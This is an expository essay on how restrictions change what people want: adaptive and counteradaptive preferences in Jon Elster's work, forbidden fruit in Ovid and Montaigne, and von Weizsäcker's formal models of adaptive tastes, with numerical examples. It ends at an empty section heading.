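# Counteradaptive preferences, forbidden fruit and sweet lemons: how restriction changes what people want

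## Four ways a restriction can change what people want

A restriction on what people can have often changes what they want. Someone who fails to get a job may decide that it was never worth having. This new preference is adaptive, because it has moved towards what is available. A teenager whose parents forbid a film may want to see it more than any other. This preference has moved away from what is available, so it is counteradaptive. The social theorist Jon Elster gave both terms their present meaning in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), an essay on whether a society should aim to satisfy people's wants when those wants depend on what people can get. Philosophers have since studied the subject for its bearing on welfare and freedom, and social psychologists have tried to find out when each kind of change happens.

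The usual starting point is Aesop's fable in which a hungry fox jumps at a bunch of grapes, cannot reach them, and walks off saying they are sour.

A preference is a comparison. To prefer grapes to berries is to want grapes more, and normally to take them if both are on offer. A person's feasible set is the set of options they can get. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), describes choice as a pair of filters. Physical, economic, legal and other constraints remove some options, and the person picks whichever remaining option they want most. For example, nobody can vote on a day without an election, however much they want to. In this account, constraints determine what people can do but don't affect what they want to do. In the fable, however, the height of the vine changes the fox's opinion of the grapes.

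The fable has only one food. Suppose there is also a bush of berries, less good than the grapes but within reach. The restriction can then raise or lower the fox's opinion of either the grapes or the berries.

| | Wanted less than before | Wanted more than before |
|---|---|---|
| **The option out of reach** | Sour grapes | Forbidden fruit |
| **The option in hand** | The grass is greener elsewhere | Sweet lemons |

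Sour grapes and sweet lemons both bring the fox's wants closer to its situation, while forbidden fruit and greener grass take them further from it. Psychologists tend to treat the first two as one process, which they call rationalisation. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) describe how people find an outcome less desirable as it becomes less probable, and more desirable as it becomes more probable, even if they disliked it to begin with. This usefully extends the fable, because in ordinary life an option is seldom wholly lost or wholly certain.

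### The same fox in each cell

Suppose the fox values the grapes at 10 and the berries at 4. It can reach only the berries, so what it gets is worth 6 less than what it wants. Now suppose the restriction changes one of these values by 3 points.

| | Grapes (out of reach) | Berries (in hand) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Sour grapes | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Sweet lemons | 10 | 7 | 3 |
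| Forbidden fruit | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| The grass is greener | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Sour grapes and sweet lemons shrink the gap by the same amount, but sweet lemons leave the fox better off, because its berries are then worth 7 rather than 4. Of the two changes that widen the gap, craving the grapes leaves the fox with berries still worth 4, while going off the berries leaves it with a meal worth 1. As Elster observed, raising the value of what a person can get does more for them than lowering the value of what they cannot. This holds only if the numbers measure amounts of satisfaction, on a scale that stays the same while tastes change. If they only rank the foods, comparing a 4 with a 7 is meaningless.

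Wanting something unattainable usually hurts. If it didn't, forbidden fruit would be harmless, since the fox has its 4 either way. Suppose each point of the gap lowers the fox's satisfaction by half a point. The fox then starts at 1 (4 for the berries, less 3 for the frustration). Sour grapes raise this to 2.5 and sweet lemons to 5.5, while forbidden fruit lowers it to −0.5 and greener grass to −3.5. The half point is arbitrary, but the order of these four results is the same for any positive reduction.

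The fox prefers grapes to berries in every row of the table, so an observer who put both foods within its reach would see it make the same choice in all five cases. The cases differ in how strongly the fox prefers the grapes, as measured by how high it would jump for them or how many berries it would give up. Only a larger shift would change the choice. If the value of the grapes fell by 8 instead of 3, they would be worth 2, and the fox would choose the berries even with ripe grapes within reach. In Elster's account, adaptation is complete when nothing outside the feasible set ranks above the best thing inside it. Here that takes a total movement of 6 points, which can be split between the two foods. For example, if the grapes fell by 3 and the berries rose by 3, both would be worth 7.

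The two counteradaptive changes can also combine, making the grapes worth 13 and the berries worth 1, a gap of 12. The value of the grapes cannot rise and fall at once, however, and it may stay the same. Elster allows for people whose desires are independent of their opportunities. They still want the grapes as much as before and eat the berries, so only the top row of the table applies to them.

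### Ovid and Montaigne

None of this was news to the ancients. Ovid, in *The Amores*, a collection of love poems from the end of the first century BC, tells a jealous husband to stop guarding his wife. "We always strive for what's forbidden: want what's denied", he writes in A. S. Kline's translation, and he compares the wife to a sick man longing for water against orders. He also describes a mare that bolted while her rider held the reins tight and stood still as soon as she felt them slacken. The mare adds something to the sick man, namely the claim that the desire depends on the restriction and will subside when it goes. (The advice suits a would-be lover rather well, and the speaker of the poem is hardly disinterested.)

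Michel de Montaigne discussed this theme in a short sixteenth-century essay, "That our desires are augmented by difficulty". In Charles Cotton's translation, published in *Essays of Michel de Montaigne*, he writes, "To forbid us anything is to make us have a mind to't". He adds that, conversely, people come to despise what they may have freely. His example is Cato, who fits both counteradaptive cells in turn, since he was sick of his wife while he was married to her and longed for her once she was with another man.

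Montaigne applied the point to divorce law. Couples in Catholic France could not divorce, and people supposed that this tied them more firmly together, but he thought it only weakened their affection. The Romans were free to divorce and, he reports, went more than five hundred years before anyone did. This is weak evidence, since early Rome differed from sixteenth-century France in many ways besides its marriage law. His view conflicts with the idea that being stuck with something makes people like it more, which implies that couples who cannot part should come to think better of each other.

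### A change of taste or a change of belief

The fox in the fable is, strictly speaking, a poor example of a changed preference. Richard Holton explains in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) that the fox is mistaken about the grapes, which are not sour. If it had merely stopped wanting them, it would have made no mistake. The error is clearer in La Fontaine's French version, where the poet describes the grapes as apparently ripe before the fox calls them too green.

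A change in belief and a change in taste can lower the value of the grapes by the same amount. Suppose a ripe bunch is worth 10 to the fox and an unripe bunch is worth nothing. If the fox was certain the grapes were ripe and now thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance, their expected value falls to 7, even though it likes ripe grapes as much as before. Another fox is still certain the grapes are ripe but cares less for sweetness than it used to, so a ripe bunch is now worth 7 to it. Giving each fox one of the grapes would tell them apart. If the grape is sweet, the first fox goes back to valuing the bunch at 10, while the second stays at 7 because it already expected a sweet grape.

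With people, the distinction is often clear from what they say. Elster imagines an employee who hoped for a promotion and did not get it. If he tells himself that his superiors are afraid of his ability, he has distorted the facts and may want the job as much as before. If he instead decides that the job is not worth having, his preference has changed.

Forbidden fruit needs the same care, because a restriction can make something more attractive by changing what people believe about it, without changing their tastes. Ovid tells a husband that men pursue his guarded wife less for her beauty than for his devotion to her, because they suppose something about her must captivate him. They infer her appeal from the way he guards her, and their taste in women need not have changed. Similarly, a reader may think that a banned book probably contains something interesting because an official thought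 it worth suppressing. She wants it for its supposed contents, and would lose interest if a friend who had read it told her it was dull. If she had a counteradaptive preference in the strict sense, she would know the book was dull and still want it because she could not have it.

The proverb about greener grass is ambiguous in this way. Literally, it describes a mistake about the colour of the neighbour's lawn, and Elster used it in this sense in 1982. Later, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, he used it for counteradaptive preferences in general. In the grid it has a narrower meaning than either, a fall in the value of what one already has.

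### Motives, plans and autonomy

The term "counteradaptive preference" describes a pattern of wanting, whatever its cause. One possible cause is reactance, which psychologists define as the motivation to recover a threatened freedom. Elster gives the example of a small boy whose parents hide a drum to keep him from playing with it.

Reactance may well make the boy want the drum more, but it can have other effects. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, an article on persuasion, mentions hostility, arguing back and disparaging whoever sent the message. Reactance can even turn people against something they are free to have. Elster notes that children sometimes refuse every suggestion for how to spend the day, even their own favourite, because they do not want to feel imposed upon. A preference for what is out of reach can also occur without reactance. Montaigne had an old horse that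 soon tired of its own mares but neighed furiously at any strange one that passed the paddock. Nobody had threatened the horse's freedom, and a liking for novelty is enough to explain its behaviour.

A fox that noticed it was making itself miserable over the grapes might try to learn to enjoy berries. If it succeeded, it would arrive at 10 and 7, the same figures as in the sweet-lemons row. Elster calls this deliberate reshaping of one's own desires character planning, and associates it with Stoic and Buddhist thought. Adaptive preferences in his sense form unintentionally, through a drive the person doesn't notice. Only the history of the preference distinguishes the two cases, since the figures are the same.

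Philosophers care about that history because of autonomy. Roughly, a preference is autonomous when it is the person's own and not merely the product of pressure or of some blind process in the mind. Theories differ on what this requires, and Elster admitted he had no criterion for it, but he was sure that sour-grapes preferences are not autonomous. La Fontaine was more lenient. Elster's 1983 book opens its chapter "Sour grapes" with lines by La Fontaine, who ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining.

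The other three cells are harder to judge. The philosopher Steve Fuller suggests in *Adaptive Preference* (2017) that sweet lemons are not as obviously irrational as sour grapes, because people who make the best of a bad outcome may be discovering what they valued all along. Forbidden fruit is harder to classify. Someone who still wants what others deny her seems independent, because she has not resigned herself to the denial. But if she wants it only because they deny it, the restriction has shaped her desire, just as the height of the vine shaped the fox's.

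## Elster on wanting what is out of reach

Jon Elster wrote far more about sour grapes than about forbidden fruit. His 1982 essay introduces counteradaptive preferences as the opposite of adaptive ones and mentions them briefly a few more times. He later reworked the essay as a chapter of *Sour Grapes*, whose index lists only two pages for them. He nevertheless makes the strong claims that nobody could choose to have such preferences and that they cause less trouble for ethics than sour grapes do. Both claims conflict with other things he says in the same essay.

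In the essay, Elster attacks utilitarianism, which he treats as the view that a just society satisfies people's wants. If a rule kept the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian would see no loss, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it expects to go without them, so its opinion is a poor justification for the rule. Forbidden fruit raises the opposite worry. A utilitarian would see a large loss because the want is strong, even though the want might not exist without the rule.

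### Paris and London

Elster's example is someone who prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. His situation shapes what he wants, as it does for the fox who rejects the grapes he can't reach, but in the opposite direction. Elster then asks how much such wants should count. If a person wants a fruit only because it is forbidden, does she lose anything by not having it, and would she gain anything by getting it if she then stopped wanting it?

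Elster says ordinal utilitarianism has no answer, because it uses only people's rankings of the options and not how much better one is than another. The man ranks London first when he lives in Paris and Paris first when he lives in London, and ordinal utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer one ranking to the other. Cardinal utilitarianism also uses amounts of satisfaction, so it can compare life in Paris with Paris tastes to life in London with London tastes. Elster makes this comparison for a labourer who might live in the city or in the country. If the man gets 5 units of satisfaction while living in Paris and 6 while living in London, cardinal utilitarianism implies that he should live in London, even though he will want to leave.

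The cardinal method gives an odd result for forbidden fruit. Suppose the fox again has berries worth 4 and still suffers half a point of frustration for each point by which the grapes are worth more. This time it wants the grapes only because it can't reach them, so they are worth 13 on a high vine and 2 on a low one. When the vine is high, the fox's satisfaction is 4 minus 4.5, or −0.5. If someone lowers the vine, the fox loses interest in the grapes, and its satisfaction rises to 4. Access is worth 4.5 points to the fox although it never eats a grape, because all the harm from exclusion came from the craving.

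Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, a long assessment of Elster's work, objects that Paris and London is the wrong example. The fox's opinion of the grapes depends on its feasible set, but the man can leave either city whenever he likes, so his feasible set is the same in both and only his location changes. Elster anticipated this objection. He grants in the essay that people usually think of tastes as depending on where someone is, but says the difference is only conceptual. A man in the country can choose among many kinds of farming, and in the city among many kinds of city life, so "living in the country" can serve as shorthand for a set of options.

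The shorthand is harmless for someone who can't easily move. But Mongin is right about wants that are supposed to react to a restriction. The difference shows if the man in Paris gets a free ticket to London and a flat there. If he keeps longing for London until the day he arrives, he is tired of wherever he lives. If the longing fades as soon as he has the ticket, he wanted London because he could not get there, which is a real taste for forbidden fruit. Elster doesn't separate these two cases. He says a drive for novelty and change causes counteradaptive preferences, which fits the first case much better than the second.

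### A drive that nobody would choose

Sour grapes are easy to explain, because wanting less relieves frustration. This relief can come from a drive that the person doesn't notice or from character planning, in which she acts on what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Both can lead to results that look the same, so a sceptic might doubt that unnoticed drives exist.

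Elster uses counteradaptive preferences to answer this doubt. He argues that nobody could choose to want things because they are out of reach, so no second-order desire can explain such wants, which leaves only "some kind of perverse drive". He adds, admitting that it is a metaphor, that this drive has the person and not the other way around. It is perverse because it makes frustration worse, whereas the sour-grapes process eases it, so comfort can't be what keeps the drive going. In 1982 he says little about what the drive is, beyond calling it a drive for novelty and change.

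Elster's claim that nobody could choose these preferences is hard to reconcile with one of his own footnotes, where he concedes that they may be useful in some larger sense because a moving target gives people an incentive. A runner who breaks fifty minutes for ten kilometres and immediately wants to break forty-eight will probably end up faster than one who is satisfied with fifty. Someone who knew this might well choose to be the restless runner. Elster also believed that happiness requires some unfulfilled wants. He cites Leibniz and Bertrand Russell, and recommends that people who plan their own characters aim for "optimal frustration". A person whose means keep growing can follow that advice only if her wants keep growing too, so she would be choosing a mild form of the preferences he says nobody could choose.

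Elster can partly reply that the runner chooses only to be restless in general. She doesn't choose to want a particular thing because she can't have it and then drop it when she gets it, and it is hard to see why anyone would. Elster also distrusts explanations that infer a thing's causes from its benefits. He says that contented subjects are good for rulers, but that the relief contentment brings to the subjects themselves explains why they are content. By the same reasoning, the usefulness of a moving target would not explain how most people with such wants came to have them. So the strong cases of forbidden fruit probably need a cause that operates without the person's awareness, while the milder ones may not.

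### Autonomy and welfare together

Elster's second claim is about release, his term for losing these preferences. In the earlier arithmetic, sour grapes raised the fox's satisfaction from 1 to 2.5, and forbidden fruit lowered it to −0.5. Release from sour grapes therefore lowers the fox's satisfaction by 1.5 points, and release from forbidden fruit raises it by 1.5. In both cases the fox's wants become its own again. With sour grapes, people may have to trade autonomy against welfare, while with forbidden fruit they can have more of both. As an extreme case, Elster mentions a person who pursues novelty through a series of apparent improvements and ends up ruined.

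Elster's main illustration of the trade-off is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. If people had been content with pre-industrial life, and industry had then raised their incomes but raised their wants faster, they would have been less satisfied than before. Yet they would not have wanted to go back. They would have preferred to move on to a society that spread the benefits of industry more widely. In invented figures, the old life might have given them 10 by their old tastes. By their new tastes, the old life is worth 2, their industrial life 6, and the society they want 12. A cardinal utilitarian has to conclude that industrialisation was a mistake, because 6 is less than 10. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction, and he compares adaptation to taking tranquillisers.

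Elster cites *The American Soldier*, Samuel Stouffer's 1949 study of US troops, as evidence that release can hurt. Soldiers were more frustrated over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Elster suggests that those with real prospects had stopped limiting their ambitions. The sociologist Robert Merton's explanation, that frequent promotion gave soldiers exaggerated hopes, fits the finding just as well.

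The claim that release from a craving for forbidden fruit leaves people no worse off depends on the restriction staying in place. A fox that values the grapes at 13 jumps higher than one that values them at 10, and if it reaches them as a result, the craving was worth having. Similarly, people who badly want something because an authority has banned it may campaign until the authority lifts the ban, and curing them of the desire beforehand would have left them worse off. Elster hints at this in a footnote about incentives, but he doesn't connect it with his argument about welfare.

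Release also looks very much like sour grapes when the ban is unjust. Suppose a woman's country bars women from its universities, and she wants to study all the more because of it. Ten years later she no longer wants to, and is happier. If the ban had only strengthened a wish she would have had anyway, release would remove only the added strength, so losing the whole wish would be sour grapes, as with Aesop's fox. The fox's case is easy to judge because it valued the grapes at 10 to begin with, so a fall from 13 to 10 is release and a fall from 13 to 7 is sour grapes. A woman who grew up under the ban has no earlier figure. Her government can call her old wish a mere hankering after forbidden fruit, her friends can call her new contentment resignation, and we can't tell from her present wants which of them is right.

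Counteradaptive wants cause a further problem for Elster's account of freedom. He suggested two signs that a person's wants are not just products of her circumstances. One is that she wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to. The other is that she wants to do many things she is not free to do, since someone whose wants had shrunk to fit her situation would not have such wants. He even says that, other things equal, a person with more of these wants is freer, or more likely to be free.

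The first sign works well against both kinds of distortion. If an option is open to someone, she can't want it because it is closed, and if she could also refuse it, she doesn't want it merely because she is stuck with it. The second sign works only against sour grapes. Someone who wants whatever she can't have will have many unfulfilled wants, and so would count as remarkably free. Elster hedges by saying that unfulfilled wants are a reason to think a person's wants autonomous "or at least non-adaptive". Counteradaptive wants are non-adaptive, but his conclusion about freedom holds only if they are also autonomous.

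### The no-reversal condition

Because direct evidence of how people's wants formed is usually missing, Elster also proposes a formal test, which he calls tentative. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, and let x P₁ y mean that a person strictly prefers x to y when S₁ is the set she faces. Her preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair of options x and y, within reach or out of it, such that

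x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Under Elster's condition, a change in what a person can get must never reverse a strict preference, though it may turn a preference into indifference or indifference into a preference. Elster allows these smaller changes because people have little need for fine distinctions among things they can't have, and new need for them among things that have just become available. They have no such reason to reverse a ranking. If the fox used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, giving up on grapes should not reverse that preference.

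Elster gives the example of a free civilian who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. He has reversed two of his three comparisons. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have called it a "truly Stoic mastery of self".

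| Case | Ranking before | Ranking after | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from Paris to London | London above Paris | Paris above London | No |
| Camp, the man who wants to be a guard | Free, prisoner, guard | Guard, free, prisoner | No |
| Camp, the Stoic | Free, prisoner, guard | Free and prisoner equal, then guard | Yes |
| Sweet lemons, berries rise to 10 | Grapes 10, berries 4 | Grapes 10, berries 10 | Yes |
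| Sweet lemons, berries rise to 11 | Grapes 10, berries 4 | Grapes 10, berries 11 | No |
| Forbidden fruit, grapes rise to 13 | Grapes 10, berries 4 | Grapes 13, berries 4 | Yes |

Sweet lemons pass Elster's test as long as the fox doesn't come to prefer the berries he can reach to the grapes he can't. The would-be guard is an extreme case of sweet lemons, since he now ranks what was his worst option as the best merely because it is one of the two he has left.

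Forbidden fruit passes the condition in the table because the fox preferred the grapes from the start, so raising their value reverses no ranking. It would pass even if the grapes were worth 1,300. The condition rules out forbidden fruit only when the ban lifts the forbidden option above something the person used to prefer. If a reader values a dull book at 3 and a good novel at 6, and a ban raises the dull book to 8, her preferences fail. A reader who already liked the banned book best passes, even if the ban has made her obsessed with it. The condition gives these results because it uses only rankings, the same lack of information that Elster criticizes in ordinal utilitarianism.

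In *Explaining Social Behavior* Elster illustrates sour grapes with a person who ranks four options A, B, C, D and then learns that she can't have A. If she adapts, her ranking becomes B, A, C, D. She fails the condition because she has reversed A and B, even though she chooses B, as she would have with her old tastes. If she overadapts and ranks them C, B, A, D, her choice changes too. He thought such overshooting was common in societies with fixed social ranks. Counteradaptive wants are harder to detect from choices, because the option that moves up is one the person can't choose.

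### What a reversal can prove

Mongin found that Elster's two formal signs of autonomy conflict in the Industrial Revolution example. After industrialisation, people want a society better than the one they have, which Elster takes as a sign that they are no longer adapting. But they have also switched from preferring the old life to preferring the industrial one, and Elster's other condition rules out such a reversal. Mongin also doubts whether people before the Industrial Revolution could have ranked industrial societies that they had no way of imagining.

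The conflict arises because a reversal involves two rankings, and the condition doesn't identify which of them is adapted. Elster thinks the pre-industrial wants were. He may be right, but the reversal doesn't show it, so he has to rely on his view of the history. Learning creates a similar difficulty. A labourer who dreads the city, moves there and finds that he likes it has reversed a strict preference. Elster regards preferences informed by experience of both options as the best guide for social choice, so he can't want to disqualify this man. He distinguishes learning from adaptation by asking what happens if the labourer goes home. If the labourer learned something about the city, he will usually go on preferring it, and if he merely adapted, his old preference will return. Addiction is an exception, since it can outlast the circumstances that produced it. This second test works well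 for the Paris and London example, where the man's preference reverses with every move, so he can't be learning that one city is better.

Elster says repeatedly that, in general, only the process by which a want formed can distinguish a planned change from a blind one, and he ends the essay by saying that "ethics needs history", so it is strange that his condition depends only on results. The most charitable reading is that the condition detects symptoms, which are useful when the history is unknown. A fox that becomes indifferent between grapes and berries through a drive it never notices meets the condition, and so does a Stoic who worked for years to become indifferent. Meeting the condition is therefore weak evidence of autonomy, while failing it is stronger evidence that something other than planning changed the want, provided that learning can be ruled out.

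Another symptom, Elster says, is that unintended adaptation usually makes people think less of what is out of reach, while people who deliberately reshape their wants try to think better of what they have. A man in a disappointing marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. By this test, sweet lemons would seem deliberate. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory can't express the difference between valuing one option less and valuing the other more, because its scale has no fixed zero. Grapes at 7 and berries at 4 describe the same preferences as grapes at 10 and berries at 7, where 3 has been added to both values.

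Elster's later work also contains a clear case of blind upgrading. In *Explaining Social Behavior* he suggests that Broadway audiences now give more standing ovations because tickets have become so expensive. Someone who has spent seventy-five dollars on a poor show can't easily believe that she paid less, so without planning to, she comes to believe that the show was good. Elster relies on casual impressions and newspaper reports for the rise in ovations, but he proposes checking whether there are fewer when employers have bought the tickets, as his explanation implies. He counts such cases as sweet lemons and thinks that, although they bring peace of mind, they may reduce welfare in the long run. This view of upgrading is much less favourable than the one in the 1982 essay, where upgrading was mainly the method of people who planned their characters.

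### Forbidden fruit as one of a pair

By the late 1990s Elster had changed his mind about what kind of explanation forbidden fruit needs. In *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998), the first chapter of his book *Alchemies of the Mind*, he argues that social science has few real laws but many mechanisms. He defines a mechanism as a common, recognisable causal pattern whose triggers are unknown or whose overall result is unpredictable. He cites the psychiatrist George Vaillant, who suggested that for every child who becomes an alcoholic in response to an alcoholic home, another may avoid drink in response to the same home. Nobody can predict how a particular child will respond, but one can often explain the response afterwards.

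Elster came to pair sour grapes with forbidden fruit regularly. In *Explaining Social Behavior* he lists them with other opposed proverbs, such as "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "out of sight, out of mind." He says a given person will show at most one of the two reactions, and sometimes neither. He also argues that an autonomous person is neither a conformist nor an anticonformist, so someone who always wants what others forbid is no more independent than someone who always gives it up.

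William Ian Miller, who reviewed *Alchemies of the Mind* for the *London Review of Books*, observed that a mechanism can't predict behaviour as a law does but can make sense of it afterwards. He meant this as praise, but the inability to predict is also the main weakness of the approach. Whether a ban makes people want a thing more or less, one of the two proverbs fits the result. Elster anticipates this complaint and accepts that explaining why one outcome occurred and not the other would be better, but he maintains that recognising a case as an instance of a general pattern is still informative. This is reasonable for someone trying to understand the fox's reaction, but of little use to an official deciding whether to ban a book.

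When a restriction makes some people want a thing more and others want it less, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a book is banned in a town with a hundred readers, and fifty of them come to value it 3 points more and fifty 3 points less. The average doesn't change, so someone who saw only that figure would think the ban had affected nobody. Elster makes this argument about the children of alcoholics and about voters, some of whom back the leader in the polls while others back the underdog.

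A restriction can also have both effects on the same person. When the boy's parents hide the drum, they make it harder for him to play it but also give him a stronger motive to look for it, and Elster sees no general way to tell which effect will be stronger. He hoped research would identify the conditions that trigger each mechanism, so that a pair of proverbs could become something closer to a law. He thought an experiment with records had done this for sour grapes and forbidden fruit. People who had expected to choose a record themselves liked one more after it became unavailable, while people who had expected to receive one at random liked it less. In his reading, only the first group had a freedom to lose. Wanting to keep that freedom is a more respectable motive than the perverse drive of 1982, because a person may have good reasons for wanting to choose even if she has none for wanting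 the record.

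## Formal models of unstable wants and of reactance

Elster took his example of a person ruined by novelty from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, and supplied the numbers himself. Call the two goods meat and fish. A man has half a kilo of meat and a kilo and a half of fish a week, and someone makes him a series of offers, each replacing the one before:

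(1/2, 3/2), (3/4, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (3/8, 1/4), …

Each offer increases the food he has less of by half and takes away two thirds of the other. He accepts every time because he cares mostly about the food he is short of. After two exchanges he has exactly half of what he started with, and after twenty, less than a thousandth.

If his tastes were fixed and he wanted more of both foods, nobody could lead him down this path. He has to lose some of his taste for whatever he has just obtained. After the first exchange he is short of fish and would gladly return to his old diet, so the scheme works only if nobody offers him that diet again.

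Elster also describes the man's opposite, a very conservative person who gets the same offers in reverse order. He refuses each offer because it would reduce the food he has most of, even though accepting two in a row would double the size of his bundle. Elster likens this conservatism to adaptive preference change.

### Tastes that follow consumption

Decades later, von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, set out a general theory of tastes that depend on past consumption. Let ρ(x) stand for the tastes a person ends up with if she goes on consuming a basket of goods x. Her preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

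if y is better than x by the tastes ρ(x), then y is better than x by the tastes ρ(y).

The same must hold for "at least as good as". So a person who wanted a change and got it never wants to change back. His example is someone in Berlin who would prefer to live in Paris, and who prefers Paris even more after moving there.

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences "adaptive" when people are attached to what they are used to. He mentions sour grapes and says his meaning is closely related to Elster's, but Elster's definition concerns what a person can get, while von Weizsäcker's concerns what she consumes. A fox that goes off grapes after a month of berries fits his definition. So does a child who comes to love the piano by practising it, which Elster would call learning, and so does anyone whose tastes never change.

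If living in a city counts as consuming it, the two tests can be compared directly.

| City the person prefers | Elster's no-reversal condition | Von Weizsäcker's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, wherever she lives | Passes | Adaptive |
| Whichever city she lives in | Fails | Adaptive |
| Whichever city she does not live in | Fails | Anti-adaptive |

A liking for variety is not enough to make someone anti-adaptive. A person who wants fish after three days of meat may have stable tastes about a week's meals, and von Weizsäcker would treat the week as one basket. Elster's man with his two cities might also have stable tastes, if he really wants to spend half of each year in each city.

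### Why adaptive tastes exclude circles

Economists normally judge a change by the preferences of the people it affects. This standard is hard to apply to the woman who prefers whichever city she lives in. To solve this problem, von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get from one city to the other by an improvement sequence, a series of changes in which she prefers each new state to the one before it, judged by her tastes at the time. If such a sequence leads from city A to city B and none leads back, B is better. This method works only if no improvement sequence returns to its starting point.

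A simplified version of his two-good example shows why adaptive tastes have this property. A woman values m portions of meat and f portions of fish at

mᵃ f¹⁻ᵃ,

where the weight a depends on the diet she is used to. If that diet contains M portions of meat and F of fish, then a/(1 − a) = √(M/F), so meat counts for more with her the more of it she usually eats.

Suppose she is used to 2 portions of meat and 8 of fish, so that a equals one third. She would refuse a change to 10 of meat and 3 of fish, because she values that diet 11 per cent less than her own. She would accept 4 of meat and 6 of fish, which she values 4 per cent more. Once she is used to that diet, a has risen to about 0.45, and she values 10 of meat and 3 of fish about 3 per cent more than what she has. She accepts this change too, and once she is used to it, she values her original diet only half as much as her new one.

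She cannot return to her original diet by steps she welcomes, because every change she accepts raises V = √m + √f, which here goes from 4.24 to 4.45 to 4.89. She accepts a change when the ratios of new to old amounts of the two foods have a weighted geometric mean above 1, with weights a and 1 − a. The new V divided by the old V is the weighted arithmetic mean of the ratios' square roots, with the same weights. The geometric mean of these square roots is also above 1, and an arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, so V must rise.

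Von Weizsäcker generalizes this reasoning to cases where satisfaction is measurable. If any basket is most satisfying once people are used to it, each step of an improvement sequence benefits them twice, first through the change itself and then as they get used to it. Satisfaction therefore rises throughout the sequence and can't return to its starting level.

A person with anti-adaptive tastes values a basket less once he is used to it. If the weight in the example follows the rule a/(1 − a) = (F/M)³, the scarcer food counts for far more, and a man with these tastes accepts every offer in Elster's shrinking sequence. The first exchange looks 42 per cent better to him and the second 6 per cent better. But once his tastes have adjusted to the first exchange, he values his original diet at more than twice his new one. He would take the original diet back if offered it, and so return to where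 he started in two exchanges.

This circle also proves most of the converse, that preferences must be adaptive if there are no circles. If preferences are not adaptive, there is some pair of baskets where y looks better from x and x looks at least as good from y. Unless the second comparison is a tie, going from x to y and back is a circular improvement sequence. Von Weizsäcker handles the ties by assuming continuity.

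It is harder to prove that adaptive preferences exclude longer circles, and without further assumptions it is false. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three baskets:

| Basket the person is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Her preferences are adaptive for every pair. For instance, she wants to move from A to B and is glad once she has. But she also wants to move from B to C, and from C back to A.

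He therefore makes three assumptions, which require goods that come in continuous amounts. Continuity means that a slight change in the baskets or in the person's tastes doesn't overturn a strict preference. Non-satiation means that she prefers a basket with more of everything. An indifference curve connects baskets that a person likes equally, and regularity means that if two tastes give curves through the same basket, those curves either coincide or meet nowhere else. His Theorem 1 shows that, with two goods, these assumptions and adaptive preferences rule out all circles.

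Theorem 2 assumes that there are no circles and that, for given prices and a given budget, the person's purchases always settle on the same basket, whatever her initial tastes. There is then a function V, independent of her current tastes, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. In the example, V is √m + √f.

His 1971 result covered only two goods. He recalls in the 2005 paper that many theorists doubted it could be extended, and that nobody took it up. The 2013 paper extends it to any number of goods by also assuming that if someone can get from x to z by way of y in two welcome steps, she can also get there by way of some mixture of x and z. He considers this natural for people who dislike change, since the mixture is a smaller departure than y. The assumption is still strong, and he concedes that a much weaker one would not be enough.

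### Opposite verdicts on restless tastes

The function V gives an unexpected answer to the problem of sour grapes. Suppose the woman is used to 10 portions of meat and 3 of fish, and a shortage forces her down to 2 of meat and 8 of fish. In time she gets used to the new diet and would refuse the old one. She has lost nothing by her present tastes, but she has by V, because she would welcome each of a series of small steps from the new diet back to the old one, and no such series leads the other way. Elster thought that a theory using only rankings could not deal with such a case. But V depends on intermediate steps, which don't exist for many of the losses that interested Elster, such as a country's refusal to admit women to its universities.

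Von Weizsäcker considers counteradaptive preferences a much greater problem for ethics than adaptive ones, whereas Elster thought them the lesser problem. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker states that improvement sequences, in which a person welcomes each step, can be a basis for welfare economics if and only if preferences are adaptive. When preferences are counteradaptive, a person may welcome every step and still end up with almost nothing, so his consent no longer shows that the change was good for him.

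They differ partly because Elster is talking about people who are cured of such wants and von Weizsäcker about an economy full of people who still have them. But they also disagree. Elster thinks we can't tell how much a want should count without knowing how it arose. Von Weizsäcker compares a choice to a ballot, which counts no matter why the voter cast it. He can ignore the origins of wants only if the wants are consistent, so his argument requires them to be adaptive.

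He also argues that anti-adaptive tastes must be rare. Suppose he sells his piano for €500, immediately values a piano at more than €700, and buys a similar one at that price. He has his piano back and has lost €200. If someone then gives him €200, he is exactly where he began, although he welcomed every step. Traders would soon live off people like this, who would learn from their losses or, over a longer period, leave fewer descendants. He adds that parents who make children practise the piano rely on adaptive preferences, since otherwise practice would put them off it for life. (It does put some of them off it.)

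The argument about traders is persuasive for goods that anyone can buy and sell. It is weaker for forbidden fruit, because traders can't profit from a person's craving for something they can't supply. A smuggler might supply a banned good, but a legal ban keeps most traders out.

### Vanberg's objections

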